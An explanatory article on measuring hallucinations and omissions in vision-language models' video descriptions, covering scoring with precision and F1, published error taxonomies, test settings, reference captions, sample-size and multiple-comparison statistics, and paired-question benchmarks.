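# Measuring whether vision-language models describe video correctly: invented details, omissions and the tests for them

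## What counts as a correct description, and the kinds of error

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use VLMs to write several kinds of video description: captions for search, summaries, training text for other models, and drafts of audio description (AD), the spoken narration, fitted around the dialogue, that tells blind and low-vision audiences what is on screen. A description can assert something that is not on screen or leave out something that matters. Many readers cannot catch either error because they have not watched the video or cannot see it.

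### A ten-second example

For *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Deccan AI asked trained annotators to correct the captions that six models wrote for 196 short clips. One of the records printed in full in the paper is for a 10.6-second clip of one person sitting on a white marble floor and cleaning a tiled wall. The person holds a dark, patterned cloth in the left hand and a green plastic bottle in the right. The person sprinkles liquid from the bottle onto the cloth, cleans the tiles with it and moves the bottle out of view. At the end, the camera shifts down to the hands and the floor.

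Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro described two people on that floor, one holding the fabric and the other the bottle. It said the second person puts the bottle out of view, and then the two people squeeze and twist the fabric together. There is no second person, squeezing and twisting is the wrong action, and the description omits the cleaning of the wall. The annotator changed 58 of the 77 words.

The second person and the twisting are called hallucinations, meaning statements in a description that the video contradicts or does not support. The cleaning is an omission, meaning something on screen that the description needed for its purpose but left out. The description reports twisting where it should report cleaning, so one misreading produced both a hallucination and an omission. This happens often enough to matter for scoring, because the same misreading is then penalized twice.

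### How a video model gets from a clip to a sentence

The model works from still frames that software picks from the video file. Gemini models take one frame per second by default, according to Google's documentation, while ordinary footage has 24 or more. Some earlier open models capped the number of frames per clip, whatever its length. *Dense Video Understanding with Gated Residual Tokenization* (2025) gives caps of 32 frames for LLaVA-OneVision, 20 for LLaVA-Vid and 8 for Video-LLaVA. An image encoder turns each frame into a series of numerical units, or tokens, which go into the language model along with the request. The language model then writes the description piece by piece, and each piece depends on the frames, the request and the text already written.

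The input doesn't show what happens between two frames, so the model may have to guess. If one frame shows a full glass and the next an empty one, a fluent description needs a verb for the change, and the model supplies a likely one. It says someone drank the water, though someone may have poured it into a plant. Google's own documentation warns that the default frame rate may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes. Google's newer Flash models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model picks the segments and frame rates it needs for each request. This saves tokens on long videos, but the model can still skip the relevant part.

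Baskar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Frequency Trap*, measured the effect on 2,190 synthetic videos with known event times. They gave Gemini 3.6 Flash one frame per second and asked it to count the events. When each event left a lasting change on screen, the model reliably counted up to twelve (right on at least eight of ten versions of the clip), provided they came no faster than one per second. When each event was a blink that left no trace, the model had no reliable range. It recovered 48.1% of the lasting changes and 13.8% of the blinks. The two kinds of video also looked different, so persistence may not explain the whole gap.

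Their data contain guesses as well as misses. In clips with few, slow events, the model listed an average of 1.19 event times for every real event, and about half of those times matched no real event. Extra frames made the model's totals more accurate, but it could almost never identify when the events happened. On a task with a bouncing ball, sampling four frames per second raised the share of correct totals from 19.6% to 29.3%, yet only 4.7% of the bounce times the model listed matched a real bounce.

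Models often fill gaps with whatever keeps the story going. In *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this pull towards a coherent storyline a "narrative prior". They made 9,000 composite videos by splicing a clip from one video into another, then compared the models' captions with lists of the events. In one example, a resort commercial, BLIP-3-Video described a scene transition that never occurred. In another, a vacuum cleaner commercial, it left out a shot of a noise meter that did not fit the rest.

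Their cleanest test kept the same eight frames of a video and added a single frame from the foreign clip. The share of hallucinated events rose slightly in all three models (from 0.249 to 0.266 in LLaVA-OneVision, for instance). All three also omitted the foreign clip more often in the composite than when they saw it alone. The omission rate rose from 0.684 to 0.830 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, but only from 0.560 to 0.584 in LLaVA-OneVision. Lee and colleagues attribute the increase to the narrative prior, but that inference is weaker than it looks, because the models saw eight frames of the clip when it was shown alone and only one in the composite. More frames generally helped. When mPLUG-Owl3 went from 8 frames to 64, its share of hallucinated events fell from 0.367 to 0.215 and its share of omitted original events from 0.596 to 0.377. LLaVA-NeXT-Video stopped improving on hallucination at 32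 frames. These are small open models, well behind current ones, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact figures.

Missed frames do not explain every error. At one frame per second, the marble-floor clip yields about eleven stills, and the hands must have been in most of them. A likelier cause is the other risk that *Less from More* (2026) attributes to sparse frames, which is that they emphasize misleading static cues. A still of two hands on a wet cloth fits wiping and wringing about equally well.

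### Why one number is not enough

A test has to count both hallucinations and omissions. If it counted only hallucinations, an empty description would get a perfect score because it contains no false statements. If it counted only omissions, it would favor a very long description that mentioned every object and action that might be in the video.

The usual way to do this borrows two measures from information retrieval. Precision is the share of a description's claims that are true. Recall is the share of the reference's content that the description covers, where the reference is a description that a human wrote or approved. If the model makes M claims, the reference contains N facts, and K of them match, then

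P = K/M and R = K/N.

F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that does very well on one and very badly on the other therefore gets a low F1.

For the marble-floor clip, the annotator's corrected text can serve as the reference. One reasonable way to cut up the two texts gives eight facts and seven claims:

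| Corrected text | Model's text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| There is one person | There are two people | No |
| Sits on a white marble floor | Sit on a white marble floor | Yes |
| Dark, patterned fabric in the left hand | Dark, patterned fabric on the left | Yes |
| Green plastic bottle in the right hand | Green plastic bottle on the right | Yes |
| Sprinkles liquid on the cloth | (nothing) | No |
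| Cleans the tiled wall with the cloth | Both squeeze and twist the fabric | No |
| The bottle moves out of view | The bottle moves out of view | Yes |
| The camera shifts down to hands and floor | The camera shifts down to hands and floor | Yes |

Five match, so precision is 5/7, or 0.71, and recall is 5/8, or 0.63. F1 is 2 × 0.714 × 0.625 / (0.714 + 0.625), or 0.67.

That is a high score for a text that gets the number of people and the whole point of the clip wrong. One reason is that every claim counts the same, so the position of the camera weighs as much as the cleaning. Another is lenient scoring. The model assigned the fabric and the bottle to two different people, and a strict scorer would fail all three claims about these objects for that reason. Only two matches would then remain, and precision would drop to 2/7, recall to 2/8 and F1 to 0.27 for the same video and description.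 Any F1 score for descriptions therefore depends on how someone split the text into claims and how strictly they judged the matches, so a comparison between models means little unless both went through the same procedure.

F1 is low at both extremes, as it should be. A one-line description, "a hand holds a green plastic bottle", has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/8, for an F1 of 0.22. A long one that covers all eight facts and adds 24 wrong guesses has a recall of 1, a precision of 8/32 and an F1 of 0.40. An empty description has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined, so scoring it requires a rule. Baskar and colleagues set both precision and F1 to zero when a model reports nothing.

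*Vript* (2024) adopted F1 for an early benchmark of this kind because shorter model captions tended to contain fewer hallucinations simply because they contained fewer details. Each video in the test set comes with two human captions of about 250 words. Video-LLaMA had component scores of 65.1 and 15.1, which combine to an F1 of 24.5, compared with a plain average of 40.1.

Khedia and colleagues found no evidence across their six models that those that leave more out invent less. When annotators read the captions section by section, the rates of omission and factual error had a correlation of −0.02. Six models is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to measure both faults rather than infer one from the other.

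### Contradicted, unsupported, or a matter of interpretation

The definition above covers two kinds of hallucination, which call for different checks. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) give the example of a caption about a man playing the drums in the school, when the video shows a woman playing drums in an unidentified place. They call "man" contradictory because it conflicts with the footage. They call "in the school" invented because the footage doesn't reveal where she is, though she may well be in a school.

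A checker can settle a contradiction by pointing to a frame. Establishing that a claim has no support means watching the whole clip, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. A contradicted word usually has a correct replacement, while an unsupported one can only be deleted. A test that counts only contradictions won't penalize a model for inventing details about things the camera did not show.

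Some claims rest on knowledge from outside the video. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates answers that contradict the video from answers that contradict verifiable facts about the world. A caption that places an unidentifiable street in Lisbon might be true and still have no support in the footage. Whether to count that as an error depends on what other information the model had. A person writing audio description for a film knows the characters' names from the script and should use them. A model given only ten seconds of silent video is guessing if it names the person on screen, even if the name is correct.

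Descriptions of mood and motive are even harder to judge. A viewer can check whether "the person scrubs the wall" is true, but adding "angrily" might follow from the speed of the arm or might be the describer's own reading. Yang and colleagues restrict their questions about world knowledge to what people can verify objectively, and exclude subjective or ambiguous claims. Khedia and colleagues keep such claims in their scheme but count them as errors only where the video does not support them. Their test is "Could any viewer verify this from the footage alone?" A description of tears running down a face passes, but "she regrets the argument" fails unless the video shows the argument and something like regret.

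Facts are hard to separate from interpretations, even for people who deliberately try. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) bars subjective properties from its test material, yet its rules count describing a "gorgeous girl" as an "ugly girl" as an attribute error, alongside wrong colors and wrong clothing. For measurement, it is sensible to give interpretations their own label. If scorers have to call each one true or false, the score will partly reflect the scorers' temperaments.

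### An omission depends on what the text is for

No description contains everything on screen, so counting omissions requires a list of what should have been included, and that list depends on what the description is for.

For a search index, the text must contain whatever people will look for. Someone who searches for "cleaning bathroom tiles" will not find the marble-floor clip through the model's description, because it omits the cleaning. The bottle's color hardly matters, unless the library belongs to the company that makes the bottle. Khedia and colleagues note that in retrieval and clipping, a description that reads well but places an action three seconds away from where it occurred is defective. Their definition of an important omission suits this kind of use, because it covers central events and information needed to describe the content adequately, but not optional background.

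A caption for training another model has to cover more than one for search. If the model is supposed to learn what a downward camera movement or a patterned cloth looks like, the caption must mention it, and background that a searcher would ignore becomes relevant. The 250-word reference captions in *Vript* come closer to meeting this need.

Audio description has to fit in the pauses between lines of dialogue, and its listener also hears the soundtrack. A describer with two seconds might say "She wipes down the tiles" and omit the bottle, the floor and the camera. That description is complete for its purpose. But if the listener can hear the bottle spray and the plot depends on what is in it, it may be better to use the two seconds to describe the bottle.

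The effect on recall can be drastic. Against the eight facts in the table above, which roughly suit a training caption, the model's text scored 0.63. An audio describer's list for the same clip might have only two items, the liquid on the cloth and the cleaning of the wall. The model's text covers neither, so its recall would be zero. Precision changes much less, because the text's purpose doesn't affect whether a claim about the video is true. Since recall depends on purpose, omission rates published for one use are a poor guide to another. Lee and colleagues, for example, count an omission whenever a caption lacks an event from the annotated list, but that list was not written for blind viewers.

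### Two published schemes in one table

A score measures how much of a video description is wrong, but for most practical decisions people also need to know what is wrong. Two schemes from 2026 take opposite approaches to listing the kinds of error.

Chen and colleagues built VidHalLoc, a set of 2,000 test items, to test automatic hallucination detectors. Each item pairs a true statement about a video with a false one that differs in exactly one detail. Of the eight types of detail, five concern things and their properties or arrangement (existence, category, quantity, attribute, spatial relation) and three concern change (action, temporal order, camera). Khedia and colleagues gave annotators who were correcting real model output six error labels, fixed in advance: factual error, important omission, camera or shot misunderstanding, segmentation, unsupported inference, and temporal or order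 error. Annotators also had a free-text field for anything else. The labels include segmentation because the models had to return both a summary and a timeline with a separate description for each stretch of the clip.

The table merges the two, and adds some errors for which one scheme or both have no proper place.

| Error | On screen | In the description | Chen and colleagues | Khedia and colleagues |
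|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A room with no animal in it | A dog lies by the door | Entity existence | Factual error |
| Category | A basketball | A soccer ball | Entity category | Factual error |
| Quantity | Three cups | Four cups | Entity quantity | Factual error |
| Attribute | A closed door | An open door | Attribute value | Factual error |
| Spatial relation | A lamp left of the bed | A lamp right of the bed | Static relation | Factual error |
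| Action | A man opens a door | A man closes a door | Action predicate | Factual error |
| Wrong agent | The woman pours the tea | The man pours the tea | Excluded | Factual error |
| Temporal order | She waves, then locks the door | She locks the door, then waves | Temporal relation | Temporal or order error |
| Wrong camera move | The camera zooms out | The camera zooms in | Camera predicate | Camera or shot, as the nearest fit |
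| Camera taken for the world | The camera pans past a parked car | The car drives off | Action predicate | Camera or shot |
| Omission | A person cleans a wall | No mention of the cleaning | None | Important omission |
| Segmentation | One event ends at 4 seconds and another begins | A single entry for 0 to 9 seconds | None | Segmentation |
| Unsupported inference | A man sits alone at a table | He is waiting for his wife | Excluded | Unsupported inference |
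| Unsupported visual detail | A drummer in a place the footage does not identify | She drums in a school | No clear place | No clear place |

The largest gap in VidHalLoc is omission. Under its rules, leaving something out is not a contradiction unless the text claims to be exhaustive, because the false statement in each pair must conflict with the video. The rules also exclude errors about who performed an action, claims about cause, intent and atmosphere, and the number of times an event repeats. A detector could therefore score perfectly on all eight error types and still pass a description that credits a rescue to the wrong person or leaves the rescue out.

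Khedia and colleagues cover a wider range of errors but use coarser categories. Six of VidHalLoc's eight types fall into their single mode of factual error, so a developer can't learn from a count of factual errors whether a model confuses objects or actions. They also have no obvious category for the drummer's school, because their unsupported inferences concern intent, emotion, identity, cause or relationship, not location.

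The two schemes define camera errors differently. In VidHalLoc, a camera error is a wrong name for a camera movement or an edit. In the other scheme, it is a camera movement described as an event in the scene. Khedia and colleagues give the example of a 9.4-second clip of small dark spheres on a white surface. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the camera's forward movement and attributed the apparent drift to the spheres, so it described them as rolling towards the foreground when they roll towards the background. VidHalLoc's rules would class this as an action error, because the description gives an object the wrong motion. Two studies that each follow their own definition could therefore report quite different rates of camera error on identical captions.

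Errors in real captions are also hard to sort into types. VidHalLoc's two human checkers chose the same type for 96.63% of a sample of 800 items, but each of those items has one planted error. The extra person on the marble floor could count as an invented entity or as a miscount, and the action the caption gives her is a further error. Khedia and colleagues told annotators to use the camera label alone when a camera misreading had caused a factual error. Annotators nonetheless put both labels on 92 of the 305 sections they marked for camera errors.

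Neither scheme has an error type for sound, or for a sentence spoken over the dialogue. Khedia and colleagues removed the audio before their models saw the clips. Removing it loses little for search in most footage, but in audio description, a sentence that drowns out a line of dialogue is a fault even if it is true and complete.

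## Setting up a test: videos, model settings and sample size

The clips, settings and reference chosen before scoring can each change which video model ranks first. The number of clips also limits how small a difference the test can detect.

### Which videos

It is safest to test on clips that resemble the footage the model will describe, because the kinds of footage that cause errors differ between models. In the study by Khedia and colleagues, annotators rejected 52.4% of Qwen3.8-27B's clip summaries when the camera was handheld and 26.3% when it stood on a tripod. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46.8% and 43.6%. A test on tripod footage would put the Qwen model well ahead, and a test on handheld footage would put it slightly behind. The size of this reversal is uncertain, because each group had only about 60 clips and a language model assigned the camera labels from written descriptions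 rather than from the video. Across all six models, annotators also accepted more summaries for footage of people and their activities (72.6%) than for domestic scenes (54.5%). Fast motion made no reliable difference, although the researchers had expected it to be harder.

Most caption tests use short clips. The median length in that study was 10 seconds. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) used 500 videos with an average length of 26 seconds, and both hallucination and omission rose slightly with duration (a correlation of about 0.25). Neither test can show how well a model describes a feature film, in which it has to recognize a character who was last on screen an hour ago. "Long video" has no standard length. Videos average 7.9 minutes in one long-video benchmark and 67.3 minutes in another, according to *Meta-Video* (Jahagirdar, Kukleva and colleagues, 2026), a study of how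 test settings affect scores.

Whether the test videos should include on-screen text and dialogue also depends on the purpose of the test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *VidCapBench* to test captions for training video generators. They used text-recognition software to keep on-screen text to a minimum, and they filtered out very complex scenes. A test for audio description needs videos that show signs, letters and phone screens, because the describer has to read them out when the plot depends on them. It also needs clips with dialogue, because the description has to fit around the speech.

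The model may also have seen the clips in training, along with captions for them. VidCapBench samples videos from well-known open datasets and adds segments from YouTube and other public platforms so that at least some of the material will be new to the models. This limits the problem. To measure it, a tester can compare scores on older clips with scores on similar clips that appeared after the model's release. If the two groups are equally hard, lower scores on the newer clips would suggest that the model memorized some of the older ones.

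### What the model receives

Of all the settings, the number of frames has the best-documented effect on rankings, although most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions about videos rather than captions. Jahagirdar and colleagues ran two small open models on seven benchmarks. With four frames per video, InternVL3.5-4B beat Qwen3-VL-4B 52.3% to 48.7%, but with 128 frames it lost 58.4% to 61.1%. In *ARGUS*, which scores captions, extra frames reduced omissions in every model tested but did not always reduce hallucinations.

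Developers usually publish scores from the frame settings that suit their own model. *Frame Sampling Strategies Matter* (Brkic, Filali Razzouki and colleagues, 2025) compared three small models on the benchmark MVBench. The published scores were 70.0% for InternVL3, 67.0% for Qwen2.5 and 64.9% for Ovis2, but Ovis2 had received at most 12 frames per video, while Qwen2.5 could take up to 768. When all three received the same frames, they nearly tied, with 65.8% for Ovis2, 65.1% for InternVL3 and 64.3% for Qwen2.5. Giving every model the same frames can still be unfair, because InternVL3 normally gets 16 evenly spaced frames and the shared rule of two frames per second gave it fewer on the shortest clips.

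Less visible settings can matter just as much. Jahagirdar and colleagues collected published scores for one unchanged model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found that they differed by up to 19.5 points on a single benchmark, while the improvements claimed in those papers were typically 2 to 5 points. They then varied the settings one at a time. Switching between two common programs for running the model moved its score on their own benchmark from about 24% to about 30%, because one program converted the video into separate images, which skipped the step where the model merges neighboring frames. The choice of decoder, the software that extracts frames from the file, could lower the MVBench score by ten points (from 59.2% to 49.1%), though it did not change the overall order of the models. Resolution hardly mattered, but I would not assume the same for captions that have to report what a sign says.

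The people who write or check the reference should get the same sound as the model, unless the test is meant to measure what the model misses without it. Khedia and colleagues muted the clips for the models but gave annotators the original files, 15 of which had audible sound. If an annotator hears a kettle whistle and includes it in the correction, a model that received silent video is penalized for an omission it could not have avoided.

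Prompt wording seems to matter less for captions than for multiple-choice questions. When Jahagirdar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step, it scored 30.5% at 32 frames, compared with 38.4% when they asked for a single letter. Rawal and colleagues tried several ways of requesting a detailed description from four models on 50 clips. Each model's average hallucination score changed by about two points at most, and the models' ranking stayed the same. All of those prompts asked for similar text, so the result may not apply to a request for one sentence that fits a two-second pause.

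Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next piece of text. At zero it always takes the likeliest piece, and at higher settings it gives a different caption for the same clip each time. On the benchmark Video-MME, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 50.0% to 44.9%. Randomness also makes scores less repeatable. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor solution if users will run the model at another setting, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) advises against adjusting temperature to reduce variance. A better option is to generate several captions per clip and average their scores. According to *Measuring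 all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), the noise from a model's own varying answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging removes much of it.

The last setting is caption length, which matters because a longer caption can score higher just by covering more. In VidCapBench, mPLUG-Owl3 answered more of the test questions correctly than CogVLM2-Caption (14.5% against 13.1%), but CogVLM2-Caption got more right per token. Across the 23 models in ARGUS, average caption length had almost no correlation with omission (0.09) and a weak one with hallucination (0.32). These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how the same model's errors change when it has to write a longer caption. The simplest precaution is to request the same length from every model and report the actual length of each model's captions.

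### Why "the same input" is hard to guarantee

A tester can fix all of these settings on an open model. With a commercial model, the tester uploads a file and the provider decides how many frames to take and how much to shrink them. Khedia and colleagues sent six models the same clips with the same prompt and recorded how many input tokens each provider counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 211 tokens per second of video and Kimi K3 used 2,596, about twelve times as many. Models split images into tokens in different ways, so these counts don't directly measure how much visual detail each model received. Models that used more tokens were also not reliably more accurate. Muse Spark 1.2 did about as well as Kimi K3 with 283 tokens per second.

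Test conditions differed between models in other ways too. Two Qwen models had a file limit of 6 MB, so the researchers compressed 24 clips for one and 35 for the other. When a model returned text in the wrong format, they asked again and included the error message. They did this on 55 clips for Kimi K3 and on none for Gemini. Ten companies served Qwen3.8-27B during the test. The researchers excluded a seventh model after a provider's defect forced them to regenerate 86 of its captions. They describe the result as a comparison of systems as served, which makes it suitable for choosing a service but not for determining which model sees better.

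A tester can make the inputs more equal by extracting the frames and sending them as still images. But many models process images and video differently, so this can change the scores. In tests by Jahagirdar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 5 points higher with images than with video on one benchmark at four frames, and more than 7 points lower on another at 128 frames.

### The reference

A scorer who works from a written reference never looks at the video, so the reference has to contain nearly everything a model might correctly mention. The human descriptions in *ARGUS* average 477 words, but even a description that long can leave out details. *ARGUS* penalizes a sentence that the reference neither supports nor contradicts as heavily as one that the reference contradicts, so if a model correctly reports a wall clock that the human writer left out, the clock counts as a hallucination.

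When a reference description omits true details, a model that makes only true claims can have lower measured precision than one that makes a false claim. Suppose model A makes 20 claims, all true, and the reference contains 16 of them. Its measured precision is 16/20, or 0.80. Model B makes 8 claims, of which 7 are in the reference and one is false, so its precision is 7/8, or 0.88. Longer references reduce the problem, and a tester can largely remove it by having someone check the claims missing from the reference against the video.

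Scoring omissions against a reference this dense would penalize an audio describer for leaving out unnecessary details. One solution is to mark the facts that the description's purpose requires, then compute recall on those alone and precision against the whole reference.

Correcting a model's draft is a quick way to make a reference, but the result keeps much of the draft's wording and its choice of what to mention, which favors that model and closely related models. In the data of Khedia and colleagues, a correction kept a median of 93.5% of the draft's tokens.

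### How many clips

Suppose annotators accept 70% of a model's captions on 172 clips. Another 172 clips of the same kind would give a somewhat different share. A 95% confidence interval shows how different: it comes from a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a share p on n clips, it is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here gives 70% plus or minus 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many clips.

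The better way to compare two models is to give them the same clips and look at the difference on each one, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for language models generally. If each caption is marked right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test. It uses only the clips where exactly one model is right, and tests whether they split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would.

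Say that model A alone is right on 25% of clips and model B alone on 15%. Score each clip +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average difference d is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and the variance is 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.10² = 0.39. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of clips as

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × variance / d².

Here z₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, meaning a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. The other value, z₂, is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is 7.85 × 0.39 / 0.01, or 307 clips. A common variant uses the variance that would hold if the models were equal (0.40) for the first term:

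N = (1.960 × √0.40 + 0.842 × √0.39)² / 0.10² = 312.

Either way, the answer is about 310.

The sample size depends on how often the models disagree as well as on the gap between them. If A alone were right on 12% of clips and B alone on 2%, the gap would still be 10 points, but the models would disagree on only 14% of clips and 103 clips would be enough. For the median of 40 pairs of language models, Kotawala found that the paired test needed fewer than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Pairing may help less with video captions. In the data of Khedia and colleagues, a model was only slightly more likely to fail on a clip if another model had failed on it. Judging from the published intervals, pairs of models disagreed on roughly 35% to 50% of clips, so the 40% in the example is realistic.

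Kotawala shows that users of three standard sample-size calculators get half the required number (515 instead of 1,028 in one example) if they multiply the calculator's figure for unpaired samples by one minus the correlation between the models.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing six models with each other takes 15 tests, and each test at the 5% level adds a chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. On real data from six language models and 1,497 questions, five of the 15 gaps looked significant before correction and three afterwards. The same three remained significant under Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and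 relaxes it for each larger one.

For 15 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, and z₁ rises from 1.960 to 2.935. The worked example then needs 557 clips by Kotawala's formula and 568 by the variant, so about 570 is a safe figure. With 172 clips and the same rate of disagreement, the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time is about 13 points for a single planned comparison and between 17 and 18 points after correction. That fits the result in the study by Khedia and colleagues, where only 4 of the 15 gaps remained significant after correction. A tester who cares about only two or three comparisons can use many fewer clips by naming those comparisons in advance.

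### Why a thousand sentences are not a thousand tests

Counting sentences instead of clips doesn't get around these numbers, because one misreading can make several sentences wrong, as the invented second person did in the marble floor example. Khedia and colleagues looked at 250 captions that each described four stretches of a clip. If errors had been independent, about 54 captions would have had no rejected stretches and about 4 would have had all four rejected. The actual numbers were 107 and 34.

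The usual measure of this loss is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of sentences per clip and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on sentences from the same clip. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative. The counts above imply a ρ between about 0.38 and 0.51, so those 1,000 stretches were worth roughly 400 to 470 independent ones. Writing longer captions helps less and less. With 100 clips and a ρ of 0.4, no number of sentences can be worth more than 250 independent ones.

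Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on math problems. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Clips cut from the same film resemble those variants because they share actors, lighting and camera style, so 100 clips from five films are still a small sample of films.

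The remedy is to treat each clip as the unit of analysis, or each film if several clips come from the same one. A tester can compare one score per clip, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole clips with all their sentences. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of sources. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, its intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time.

### What to report

Jahagirdar and colleagues propose an "evaluation card" that lists the settings behind every table of results. For video descriptions, a report needs at least the following:

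- the clips: how many, from how many sources, their length, genre, camera work, speech and on-screen text, when they were first published, and which ones the testers excluded
- the exact model versions, the providers and the dates of the runs
- the input: number and choice of frames, resolution, video file or still images, decoder and other software, sound, and any compression (for commercial services, whatever the provider discloses, plus the token counts)
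- the full prompt, temperature, requested and actual length, captions per clip, and the handling of retries and failed outputs
- the reference: who wrote it, whether they had sound, whether they started from a model's draft, and how the scoring treats true details that it lacks
- the rule for calling a caption right, and for each pair of models the number of clips on which only one was right
- the confidence intervals, the unit of analysis, the number of comparisons and the correction used

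## Testing with questions, put to the model or to its caption

Researchers use questions with known answers in two ways. They can show a model a video and ask about its content, which tests whether the model can check a statement. Or they can have the model write a caption, then ask a judge model (a model that scores another model's output) to answer the questions from the caption alone. This tests what the caption includes and whether it is correct. Both methods produce a percentage called accuracy, but they measure different abilities.

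### Paired questions

A model that always answers yes gets half marks on a balanced yes/no test. *VideoHallucer* (2024), the first comprehensive hallucination benchmark for video-language models, prevents this by pairing a question whose answer is yes with one whose answer is no, and giving credit only if the model answers both correctly. One pair is about a video on making beef tacos. The model should say yes when asked whether, according to the video, the cook should drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl. It should say no when asked about filling the shells and adding sour cream, cheese and lettuce, because the clip doesn't show this step, though it is a plausible way to finish a taco.

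Suppose a model ignores the video and says yes with probability p. Its chance of getting a pair right is

p × (1 − p),

which is 25% for a coin flip and lower for any model that leans towards yes or no. A model that always says yes scores zero.

The lean toward answering yes can be large. Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) ran VideoHallucer on five open systems in *Beneath the Scores*. EVA, an agent that chooses which parts of a video to watch, answered 88.3% of the true questions correctly, the highest of the five, but only 45.8% of the altered ones. It answered both questions correctly in 39.1% of the pairs, the lowest score of the five. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest pair score, 49.6%, because its accuracy was more even, at 74.6% on true questions and 68.8% on altered ones.

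VideoHallucer has 948 videos, but the number of questions varies between studies. Gong and colleagues list 1,800, while *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) used 1,952 and averaged the scores of five categories, giving each equal weight. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Details from the wrong part of the video

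*ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; accepted at CVPR 2026) uses pairs to isolate cases where a model reports something real but attaches it to the wrong event, an error that matters most in long videos. Its 200 videos average 11 minutes and consist of separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a caption for each event and people corrected it. GPT-4o then made two false versions of each caption by changing one detail.

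In one example, a news anchor reports on measles in front of a screen showing a box of measles vaccine. One false caption replaces the box with the flags of the United States and Ukraine, taken from another item in the broadcast. The other replaces it with a COVID-19 test, which appears nowhere in the video. Each false caption forms a pair with the true one, for a total of 3,200 pairs.

If a model mixes up events, borrowed details should fool it more often than made-up ones. Lu and colleagues express the gap as a ratio,

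(OutAcc − InAcc) / (1 − InAcc),

where InAcc is the share of pairs the model gets right when the false detail is borrowed, and OutAcc the share when it is made up. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 14.4% and 22.0%, so its ratio is 0.076/0.856, or about 9%. That is an estimate of how many of its failures on borrowed details came from mixing up events.

Those accuracies are below 25%, as are the overall scores of 12 of the 16 models, including GPT-4o (8.7%). *ELV-Halluc* explains in its supplement that most models cannot tell the true caption from the false one and tend to give the same answer for both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.1%, but Lu and colleagues warn against comparing it with the other models because it drafted the captions.

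The ratio is hard to interpret when accuracy is this low. SmolVLM-2.2B has an excellent ratio of 0.5% because it got almost nothing right with either kind of detail. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's ratio is 0.2%, which Lu and colleagues single out as the best among open models, but it averages two large gaps in opposite directions. The model did 8 points worse with borrowed visual details than with made-up ones, and 8 points better with borrowed statements about the situation, such as which team is leading.

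Scores for the same system can also conflict. *EVA* (2026), which introduced the agent, reports the highest ELV-Halluc accuracy among the models it compared. Gong and colleagues measured 0.6% for the same agent and could not tell from the score whether the model or the metric had failed. A model would score about 0.6% if it gave every question the same answer, or if the scoring software could not read its answers. Reporting how often the model answered yes, no or neither would show which of these had happened.

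### Changing the video and asking again

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Yang and colleagues tested for this in INFACT by asking 14 models 9,800 questions about 9,800 videos, then altering the videos and asking again. Some alterations don't change the correct answer, such as blur, compression or a false subtitle (for example, one that says someone is closing a door while the video shows them opening it). For these, the researchers report how many of a model's correct answers stay correct. They also shuffled or reversed the frames for questions that depend on the order of events. This makes the original answer wrong, so a model that relies on the order should change its answer.

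The table covers the questions about what the video shows, not those about world knowledge.

| Model | Correct on the original video | Of those, still correct with false subtitles | Of those that depend on order, changed after shuffling or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.4% | 91.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7% | 82.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.2% | 71.8% | 26.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 43.4% | 56.4% | 10.2% |

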